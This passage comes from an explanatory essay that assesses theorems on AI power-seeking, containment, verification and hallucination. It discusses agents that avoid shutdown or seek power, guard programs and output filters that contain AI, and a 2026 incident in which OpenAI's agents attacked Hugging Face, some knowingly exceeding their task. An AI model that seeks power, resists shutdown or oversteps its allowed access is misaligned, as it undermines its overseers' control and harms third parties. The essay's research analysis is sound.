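"Most reward functions" counts the possible reward functions, but developers don't choose theirs at random. If they reward only the left end state, going left is optimal. Even a mild bias towards the left state can reverse the result. Suppose its reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the rewards of the other three end states between 0 and 0.5. The left state then has a 62.5 per cent chance of being the best. As the previous section explained, every policy is optimal for some reward function, so the theorem doesn't rule out any behaviour, and its practical meaning depends on which reward functions are likely.

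Trained agents are also seldom optimal, and an agent trained on a reward function doesn't necessarily adopt that reward as its goal. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and he has written that he was wrong to reject an early warning about this. He still finds the theorems interesting when applied to goals that an agent represents internally and uses for planning.

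His follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the assumption of optimality. It shows that a decision-making procedure tends to seek power if it is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes. At the fork, one agent might go to the end state with the highest reward, another to the one with the lowest, and a third might choose by rolling a four-sided die. Averaged over the 24 arrangements of rewards, each goes right three quarters of the time, although only the first is good at collecting reward. The result would not apply to an agent designed to go left whatever the rewards are, because that agent is not retargetable.

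This covers many more kinds of agent, and Turner thinks it has a better chance of applying to realistic ones. But the tendency is still an average over parameter settings. Nearly all settings of a language model's parameters produce gibberish, and developers work hard to find the unusual ones that don't. The few settings that training finds may therefore lack a property that most settings share.

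Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They assume that the agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove under some simplifying assumptions that it is likely to avoid shutdown. The intuition is that training doesn't fully determine the agent's goals in new situations, so the counting argument still applies to the goals that remain possible.

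"Likely" requires a way to weight the remaining goals, and this is the argument's weak point. If all of them counted equally, we could learn nothing from an agent's training about its goals in new situations, much as no learner can beat chance when every labelling counts equally. Real networks do generalise because of their inductive bias, but nobody has shown whether this bias favours or disfavours goals that lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Developers can also include shutdown in training, which would rule out some of these goals. They can then test whether the agent accepts shutdown in unfamiliar situations.

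*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists three claims in its case that power-seeking AI could threaten humanity: many goals give an agent reasons to seek power, training would reinforce such goals, and misaligned systems could gain control of key levers of power. The theorem by Turner and colleagues supports only the first. For the second, the paper argues that a system with the wrong goals would behave well while it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so it would collect high rewards and training would strengthen those goals. That may be right, but it is a claim about how a particular kind of system reasons and learns, and the theorem provides no evidence for it because it only counts reward functions.

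The philosopher David Thorstad questioned the use of these theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that neither the theorems nor a leading informal argument establishes it. That power is useful doesn't mean agents will pursue it to extremes. Money, for example, is useful for nearly every human goal, but most people don't devote their lives to getting as much of it as possible, and fewer still would harm others for it. Thorstad seems right about the theorems, but his objection doesn't show that advanced agents won't seek power.

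*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis but finds two limits in the theorems. They assume that an agent maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a sum of rewards for each moment, with later rewards discounted, and they make substantial assumptions about the choices it faces. The paper argues that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict what future agents do if they will have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because gaining a little more power can take more time and effort than it is worth, whereas near-total control would help with almost any goal. How likely AI systems are to get such an opportunity depends on what people allow them to do and how well people guard against misuse of that access.

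## Undecidability and the claim that AI cannot be contained or verified

Training may not determine how a system will behave in new situations, so developers would like a program that could inspect a finished system and certify that it is safe. Computability theory, which studies which problems programs can solve, limits what such a program can do. Some writers conclude from these limits that nobody can verify or contain advanced AI.

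### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose someone claims to have written a program H that takes any program's code and an input, and always outputs correctly whether that program will stop or run forever on that input. Anyone could then write another program, D, that takes a program's code and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

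When D runs on its own code, it loops forever if H answers that it will stop, and stops if H answers that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no program can always predict correctly whether a program will stop. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with programs as rows and their code as columns, D does the opposite of what H predicts along the diagonal, where each program runs on its own code. Similar arguments appear in proofs that language models must hallucinate.

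D works only against H. As with the sorting methods, every checker fails on some case, but no single case makes them all fail, because on any given case either the checker that always answers "stops" or the one that always answers "runs forever" is correct.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to almost everything else that programs do. By Rice's theorem, a property is undecidable if it depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, and if some programs have it and others lack it. For example, it is undecidable whether a program ever prints an obscenity. The theorem does not cover properties that depend on a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

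### A program that computes first and does harm afterwards

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. It considers a procedure that decides, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm people. It then describes a program that runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and does something harmful if the computation stops. This program is harmful exactly if the computation stops, so a procedure that always recognised harm would also solve the halting problem. For example, the computation might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the program is harmful.

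The proof is correct. It concerns algorithms that must give a correct yes or no answer for every program. To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, which they define as blocking the machine when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise.

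The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which announced the paper, went further and called it "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly claims to prove from theorems by Turing and Kurt Gödel that powerful enough AI models will behave unpredictably. Alfonseca and colleagues are more careful in places. They point out that many individual programs can be predicted, and say that in practice the error rate may be arbitrarily small but not zero. The abstract of an earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called "such containment" impossible, while the published abstract says "total containment".

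The proof does not depend on intelligence. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that the uncontrollability argument would hold for any sufficiently complex agent, including humans. A person can carry out any program with pencil and paper, yet prisons hold people without predicting everything they will do.

Software can work in the same way. A guard program could monitor the harmful program as it runs and block the harmful operation just before it happens. This would not require determining whether the computation will stop, and it would not interfere with harmless runs. Web browsers similarly run scripts written by strangers without predicting what the scripts will do, but they don't give the scripts a command that erases the disk. Scripts occasionally get around this restriction through bugs, which engineers can fix.

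The claim that superintelligence cannot be contained assumes that containment requires predicting harm before the program runs. This is false for the program in the proof, because its harmful action is labelled and a guard could block it during the run. Real harmful actions are not labelled, so a guard would have to judge whether an email or an order for chemicals is harmless or part of an attack. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that in some cases no efficient filter outside a language model can catch harmful prompts or outputs.

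### Checkers that may refuse

The theorem is also compatible with a checker that certifies only programs it can prove safe and rejects all others. Such a checker never certifies a harmful program, but it has to reject some harmless ones. For example, it would reject the program with the prime-number search, which would be no practical loss.

Suppose a boiler must never heat water above 60 degrees. A checker could accept a control program only if its last step sets the boiler to the computed temperature or to 60, whichever is lower. It would reject a program without that last step, even if the program's complicated formula never gives a result above 55. The engineer can add that last step without changing how the program behaves, and the checker will then accept it. The same method works whenever a program can test whether an output is acceptable. Rejecting safe programs is then a minor drawback,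 because each has a version that behaves identically and passes.

A given checker will still fail on some programs. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that runs the checker on its own code, misbehaves if the checker certifies it, and behaves well otherwise. An accurate checker can't certify this program, so the program behaves well. Anyone who trusts the checker can work this out, although the checker can never confirm it. This is a real limit, but few people need a program that runs its own checker.

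Checkers that may answer "don't know" have also settled cases that once looked hopeless. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. They noted in 2021 that nobody had identified the five-state busy beaver, because about 40 machines remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled the question in July 2024. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the programs the collaboration developed, each of which recognises one type of endless behaviour and otherwise answers "unknown".

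*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof that a five-state machine started on a blank tape will never halt if it runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. The proof establishes whether each of the 181,385,789 machines that had to be examined halts. A question that is undecidable in general can therefore have a complete answer for a restricted class. This is consistent with Turing's result, because the methods needed become more complex without limit as the number of states grows.

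### Does an AI have to be an arbitrary program?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objects in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that developers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER also argues that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines, though it adds that complex systems may still be unpredictable in practice.

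This is a good reply, but knowing exactly which system one is dealing with is not enough. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, is a particular program, yet no checker can predict for every script whether the interpreter will do harm. The system's designers also have to limit either what it runs or what the programs it runs can do.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy accepts that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs and that developers could in theory design an AI with the safety properties they want, but he doubts that they will. He writes that a large machine-learning conference may attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as others, he gives them at most about a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI. He concludes that people have around a 91 per cent chance of having to deal with an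 "arbitrary AI".

But "arbitrary" in Rice's theorem means that the checker must cope with every possible program, while in the estimate it means that nobody designed the system with safety in mind. A noughts-and-crosses program written without regard for safety is still easy to verify, and Yampolskiy himself uses such a program as an example of fully controllable AI. His estimate may be a reason to worry about developers' priorities, but Rice's theorem adds no support to it.

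### Machines that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that provably stop. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so it always produces an output. If its input is L bits long, a computer could in principle run it on all 2^L possible inputs and check every output.

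Language models usually stop when they produce an end marker. They may never produce one, so developers also set a maximum length. An agent runs a model in a loop, where each output can lead to further steps, so the loop needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state.

Knowing that a program always stops makes its other properties decidable only if its inputs are also limited to a finite set. For example, a program might take a whole number n, run some computation for n steps, and give a harmful answer if the computation has finished by then and a harmless one otherwise. This program always stops, but it gives a harmful answer for some n exactly when the computation would eventually stop, so no checker can decide for every program of this type whether it is safe.

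When inputs have a fixed length, the problem is decidable but usually infeasible to solve. Melo and colleagues want to limit the number of possible inputs to something closer to 2^80 than to 2^1,000,000. But at eight bits per character, 2^80 inputs cover only texts of ten characters.

We also can't infer a program's values from the fact that it stops. A program can delete a hospital's records and then exit, and in the construction by Alfonseca and colleagues, the program does harm only if its computation stops. Melo and colleagues agree that stopping does not guarantee alignment, but they see it as a starting point that makes checking possible. A limit on running time does at least give people a chance to review what a system has done.

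Their main suggestion for alignment is a filter. A "judge" function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default instead. Like the cap on the boiler, this guarantees a limit on what the system can do: every output is either the default or something the judge accepted. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. For a boiler, it only has to check a single number, but for an assistant that gives medical or legal advice, it would have to capture a lot of what people care about.

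### What verifiers can do with neural networks

For real neural networks, the obstacle is usually computing time. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that deployed language models have a limited context and finite numerical precision, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them. The relevant result is Katz and colleagues' 2017 proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but that anyone who finds a violation can quickly confirm it.

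A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these never occur, and good verifiers rule out large groups of them at once. Still, if P ≠ NP, no verifier can be both exact and fast on every network.

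A faster method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single inputs. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two units each output x, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But the method tracks only each unit's range, 0 to 1, and not the fact that the two units are always equal, so it bounds the result between −1 and 1 and can't certify that it stays below 0.6. If the method handles x from 0 to 0.5 and x from 0.5 to 1 separately, it bounds the result between −0.5 and 0.5 in each half and can certify the limit. Anything the method certifies is true, and extra computation can reduce the number of safe networks it rejects.

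According to Agarwal, exact tools such as Marabou are practical for moderately sized components, including embedded controllers and safety-critical classifiers with bounded inputs. The paper leaves open how strong a guarantee a fast verifier could give for today's large language models.

Agarwal also tested interval bound propagation on a tiny network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. The output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method certified a box covering 49 per cent of this region but failed for one covering 64 per cent. This shows the method's weakness, but it doesn't show that exact verification is infeasible. Thirty-two lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, which a computer could check almost instantly. The property might turn out to be false somewhere, since the trained network was right on only 95 per cent of a grid of test points.

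### Finite tests and general guarantees

Agarwal's main conclusion is a trilemma in which no verifier can be at once sound (never certify a misaligned system), complete (never reject an aligned one) and fast. If P ≠ NP, this already follows for ReLU networks from the 2017 result. Agarwal adds an argument about evidence, meant to hold even if P = NP. A fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of these but differ elsewhere. If one is aligned and the other is not, the verifier must either certify both or reject both.

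The paper illustrates this with systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on inputs between these two values, so tests on other inputs give the same results for both.

But a verifier that can read the system's code doesn't need tests, because it can look up the threshold and compare it with 0.05. Similarly, the interval method covered infinitely many values of x with two calculations. Agarwal's argument about evidence therefore applies to verifiers that only run a system and look at its outputs, although the paper defines a verifier as receiving the system itself. Even a verifier limited to tests could distinguish these two systems by trying 0.05.

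The argument still matters because developers evaluate language models mainly by testing them. If a system passes all of 3,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of those situations. The tester learns much less about other kinds of situations, or about inputs chosen by an attacker.

Agarwal accepts that useful guarantees remain possible. Developers can use exact verification when it doesn't take too much computing time, certify a limited range of inputs, or settle for a statistical estimate. Agarwal also recommends that every safety claim state what it covers and what it leaves out. This is sensible advice whether or not the argument about evidence succeeds.

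In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses these theorems as part of a broader argument against treating alignment as a problem researchers can solve once and for all. Großmann grants that the theorems are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate for general guarantees, which must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

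This reply uses "general" in two senses. The theorems rule out a general procedure, one that gives the right verdict on every system. Großmann's conclusion is about a general guarantee for one system, covering everything it might meet after release. No procedure can verify every boiler program. The boiler program discussed here still has a general guarantee, because no input can push it above 60 degrees. Whether anyone can give a similar guarantee for an advanced AI system is an open question.

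Großmann's other argument, that rare failures add up, seems more important, and it doesn't depend on undecidability. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses will fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, which is a good reason to demand very low error rates.

### Systems that nobody wants to restrict

Defenders of the pessimistic readings can answer that boilers are irrelevant. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that machines able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need general programming languages, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. If so, verification methods for restricted programs would be useless, because the restrictions would remove what makes the machines valuable.

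Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, develops this defence in reply to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system at one moment. But an AI that rewrites its own code becomes a different system, and he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would have to be just as general and would itself need a supervisor. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

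This conclusion is too strong. Suppose the boiler program can rewrite its temperature formula every night, by any method, but cannot alter the cap. Its behaviour can keep changing forever, but the water will never exceed 60 degrees. The cap is also far simpler than the program it supervises, so the chain of supervisors ends there.

Gumbau Mezquita describes containment measures as sacrifices, such as giving up some of a system's freedom to change itself. The boiler program instead gives up range of action, since it may run any computation but can only set a temperature. An agent that writes software, sends messages and spends money can do harm in so many ways that nobody knows how to write an equivalent cap. The defence is therefore strong against anyone who expects a complete certificate for such an agent soon. However, it is strong mainly because the agent can act in so many ways and harm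 has no precise definition, and both would be problems even if the halting problem were solvable.

Narrower guarantees can still help with open-ended systems. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended task and took part anyway. To prevent it, OpenAI needed a barrier that kept the agents away from outside computers, not a procedure that predicts every program. Engineers can sometimes prove that such a barrier works as specified, and CSER mentions a similar success with an operating system. But the proof would cover only the connections the engineers thought to include, and it would not limit what agents do with the access people deliberately give them.

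## Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

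Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is unavoidable. But they define hallucination in different ways and rely on different assumptions, so a model that must hallucinate according to one theorem can fall outside the scope of another.

### Any disagreement with the truth

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the broadest definition of hallucination. Its "ground truth" is a computable function that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. A model is any program that always produces an output, and it may train on any finite number of correct examples. It hallucinates if, at every stage of training, at least one of its outputs differs from the ground truth.

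They prove that for every such model there is a ground truth that it gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. A single ground truth can also have this effect on every model in a list, provided that a computer can generate the list. The proof is a diagonal argument, like the one for the halting problem. They number the models and the questions, and define the correct answer to question 5, for example, as something that none of the first five models answers. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and on every later question.

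The correct answers in this world are defined to differ from the models' answers. If an early model answers "fish" when someone asks whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, then "fish" is wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world "is a part of the real world". This premise is doubtful because the theorem guarantees only that some ground truth defeats a given training method, not that the facts about sharks or case law do. For each of these ground truths, some program gets every answer right, but no single method can learn them all, as with the computable sequences discussed earlier.

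Xu and colleagues also list tasks that are too hard for particular types of model. One task is to write out every string of length n made from two letters. For n = 40 there are more than a trillion strings, so no practical model will finish. But most people wouldn't call an unfinished list a hallucination, and a model could decline the task.

Under the formal definition, "I don't know" counts as an error unless it happens to be the one correct output. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore asks the more useful question of how large a class of inputs a system can guarantee to answer correctly if it never hallucinates.

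Other writers have misread the theorem's scope. It applies to every architecture, and to people too if human thinking is a form of computation, but *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) cites it for the suggestion that hallucination comes from the "fundamental architecture and approach" of language models. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers that models need outside help, such as document retrieval. Xu and colleagues do say that their theorem about individual models doesn't apply to models with external knowledge. But a model with a fixed database is still a program, so someone could construct a ground truth on which it also hallucinates. The database helps only if it contains information about that ground truth.

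### Errors that nobody meets

There are infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, and a chatbot could get all of them wrong without misleading anyone. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply to Xu and colleagues by distinguishing the number of inputs that cause errors from the probability that a user enters one.

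Suppose one question comes up half the time, a second a quarter of the time, and so on, each half as often as the one before. A model that gets the first 20 right and all the others wrong is wrong on infinitely many questions, but a user will see a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues accept the negative result and strengthen it by showing that, for some assignment of acceptable answers, every program errs on infinitely many inputs. But they also prove that, whatever the acceptable answers are, a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. They compare this with data compression, where engineers accept a code that loses some messages if the total probability of those messages is tiny.

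The method in their proof memorises the answers to short questions and returns an empty string for everything else. The training data must contain only acceptable answers, and its questions must come from the same distribution as the ones users will ask. The data must also cover nearly all the short questions users are likely to ask. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10⁷¹ possible strings of 50 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the structure of language, no method can work with much less data in the worst case.

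The positive theorem is therefore no evidence that anyone can build a model that rarely hallucinates. It does refute the practical reading, because it shows that the diagonal argument sets no minimum on how often users will see errors. Suzuki and colleagues mention a journalist's article whose headline claimed that hallucinations "can't be stopped". The impossibility theorem supports that claim only if stopping them means eliminating errors on every input, however improbable. The positive theorem is less reassuring when users search for questions that cause errors, because it then matters less how rare those questions are in ordinary use.

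### Facts that appear once

Proving a minimum error rate requires a different argument, which Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that the training text contains no errors. The theorem is most relevant to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through post-training, when developers try to make them more helpful and accurate.

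A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. If we pick one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. This is also a good estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone whose birthday isn't in the training text.

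A calibrated model that always answers devotes about the same share of its output to new people, whose birthdays it cannot infer from its training data. If it guesses evenly among 365 dates, it gets about 364 out of 365 of these birthdays wrong. Its overall error rate is then 19.9 per cent, even if it correctly reproduces every birthday in its training data.

The 20 per cent is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose instead that the text covers 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 ten times each. Then only 200 of the 8,200 statements, or 2.4 per cent, are about someone who appears once.

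The full bound has three correction terms. For statistically regular facts, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

hallucination rate ≥ m − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here m is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, the number of training documents. F is the number of facts and H the number of possible falsehoods of the same kind. Each birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82. The bound is therefore below zero for the birthday example, however much training text there is. The bound is more useful for statements about who ate what, when, where and why, which have far more false versions. The third term falls below one percentage point only with more than 30,000 falsehoods per fact.

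The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues has a sharper version that also covers questions and the answer "I don't know". Again with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, 2/E is only about half a percentage point. But with 1,000 examples the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the thousand statements above. If s stays at 20 per cent, the guaranteed minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is 7.7 per cent with a million examples and 18 per cent with 100 million. "About 20 per cent" is accurate only for very large training sets.

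### From judging statements to making them

Kalai and colleagues derive this result from a more general theorem that connects producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can take the test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the model produces statements without a prompt, then

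error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. To find δ, take all the statements that the model would judge valid. δ is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the training distribution.

For questions, the theorem uses the numbers of valid and wrong answers to each question. In the birthday example, a date counts as valid only if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. The model gives each possible birthday of an unseen person a probability of 1/365, so it wrongly rejects the true one. These cases make up 20 per cent of the valid half of the test, or 10 per cent of the whole. Doubling this gives 20 per cent. The correct date and "I don't know" both count as valid answers, so subtracting 2/364 leaves a minimum error rate of about 19.5 per cent.

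Training for prediction tends to make δ small. If a base model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues cite measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

The general theorem also covers errors with other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The theorem connects such mistakes to a poor model of spelling, but it doesn't rule out a better one.

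### Models that say "I don't know"

A model can avoid hallucinating about birthdays by giving the ones it remembers and saying "I don't know" for everyone else. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model is no longer calibrated. It assigns all its responses a probability above the threshold, but if the training text always gives a date, those responses make up only about 80 per cent of the training distribution. So δ is about 0.2, which cancels the 20 per cent.

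Kalai and colleagues conclude in a heading that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." As an example of a system that wouldn't hallucinate, they describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says that it doesn't know. Kalai and Vempala had also warned that their bound does not make hallucination inevitable, despite the "must" in their title. They found no statistical reason for a base model to hallucinate about facts that appear more than once in its training data, such as most references to books and articles, or about facts it can work out from rules.

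Such a system may not be very useful, but it refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate. The practical question is how many correct answers a developer has to give up to avoid a given number of false ones.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage developers to build models that guess when they should admit ignorance. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, worth 1/365 of a point on average, therefore scores better than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at best.

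Suppose one model answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 60 right, while another gets 53 right and 2 wrong and declines to answer the other 45. The first is more accurate, although it makes 20 times as many errors. If each right answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, the second scores 51 and the first scores 20. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the abstention rate, the share of questions that a model declines to answer.

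Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence target t in each question. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a target of 90 per cent, an error loses nine points, and guessing a birthday loses almost nine points on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Vempala, 2025), a published summary of a talk by one of Kalai's co-authors, presents this scoring as a way to eliminate hallucinations. This claim is too strong, because a model whose answers at 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time will still make errors.

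The argument about grading also assumes that developers train or select models to do well on these benchmarks. This is plausible, but only experiments can show how much hallucination would fall if the scoring changed. Hallucination persists even in state-of-the-art models, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Nature, May 2026).

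Some coverage of the 2025 paper emphasised grading more than inevitability. McKay wrote in *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* that the paper suggests the solution lies "not in better technology" but in changing how the field evaluates success. This omits errors caused by poor models, which better technology can reduce, as the letter-counting example shows. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* presented the paper as a possible answer to an elusive question but added that the idea was not new.

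### Limited memory and new statements

Storing facts also takes memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that must tell facts from non-facts with limited memory, when the facts are few and follow no pattern. They prove that the model uses its memory most efficiently when it gives some non-facts high confidence, even with perfect data and optimal training.

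The problem resembles that of a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that sometimes misidentifies a non-member as a member. When members are rare, halving the rate of these errors takes roughly one extra bit of memory per member. Unlike the bound for facts that appear once in the training data, this result applies to facts that appear many times. It doesn't apply to a system that can look the facts up in a complete database.

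*Innovation* (2026) proves that a model that produces statements not in its training data hallucinates at a rate proportional to how often it does so. The result does not constrain a model that only repeats its training data. It holds even when the training set is so large that Kalai and Vempala's bound, under weaker assumptions about how facts are distributed, guarantees nothing.

But the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can solve a sum that nobody has written down.

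Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, in a very general setting, a program can make only finitely many mistakes and then produce new valid strings forever. The program sees valid examples from an unknown infinite language, which belongs to a known list of possible languages. Later work found that it may have to leave out many valid strings to avoid further mistakes. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows infinitely many errors but limits their rate, and proves that collections of languages form a strict hierarchy according to that rate.

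### An impossibility with switches

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, uses "hallucination" for something else again. He treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some of the relevant knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. He then proves that, under certain conditions, no way of combining them can do all of the following:

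- report their knowledge truthfully
- add no confidence beyond what they supplied
- keep every relevant part involved
- give the best answer that their knowledge supports.

Karpowicz describes these conditions as switches. In his first model, the conflict arises only if the parts compete over a fact that they all hold. In his second, it arises only if they give different probabilities to the word that actually comes next. When the condition isn't met, the conflict disappears in the examples he gives. His third model concerns the transformer, the network design behind most language models. There the conflict can arise without disagreement between the parts, but this depends on how he assigns credit to them. Under a different rule for assigning credit, the conflict again arises only if a condition is met.

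The second model relies on Jensen's inequality. Suppose two parts give the next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, they lose 0.11 and 2.30 points, an average of 1.20. Averaging their forecasts first gives 0.5, which loses only 0.69. The difference of 0.51 is the kind of imbalance that Karpowicz measures, and it vanishes if both parts give 0.5. This difference doesn't depend on whether the finished sentence is true.

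Karpowicz agrees that his theorems don't prove that an answer is false or that every model or query must fail. He defines hallucination as excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer. This is far from the everyday meaning, as his own example shows. A user asks about the outcome of trade talks, and the model has information that the talks took place but none about how they ended. It could say exactly that. Karpowicz accepts that this reply is truthful and uses the information the model has, and objects only that users may find it irritating and unsatisfying. The example therefore shows a conflict between honesty and pleasing the user, but an honest answer is still available.

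### Detecting hallucinations with and without labelled errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that whether a program can detect a model's hallucinations depends on the evidence the program is given. Their detector is given a list of possible "languages", each a complete set of true statements. It receives examples from the real language and can check what the model would output. After each example, it must state whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if its verdicts are correct from some point on.

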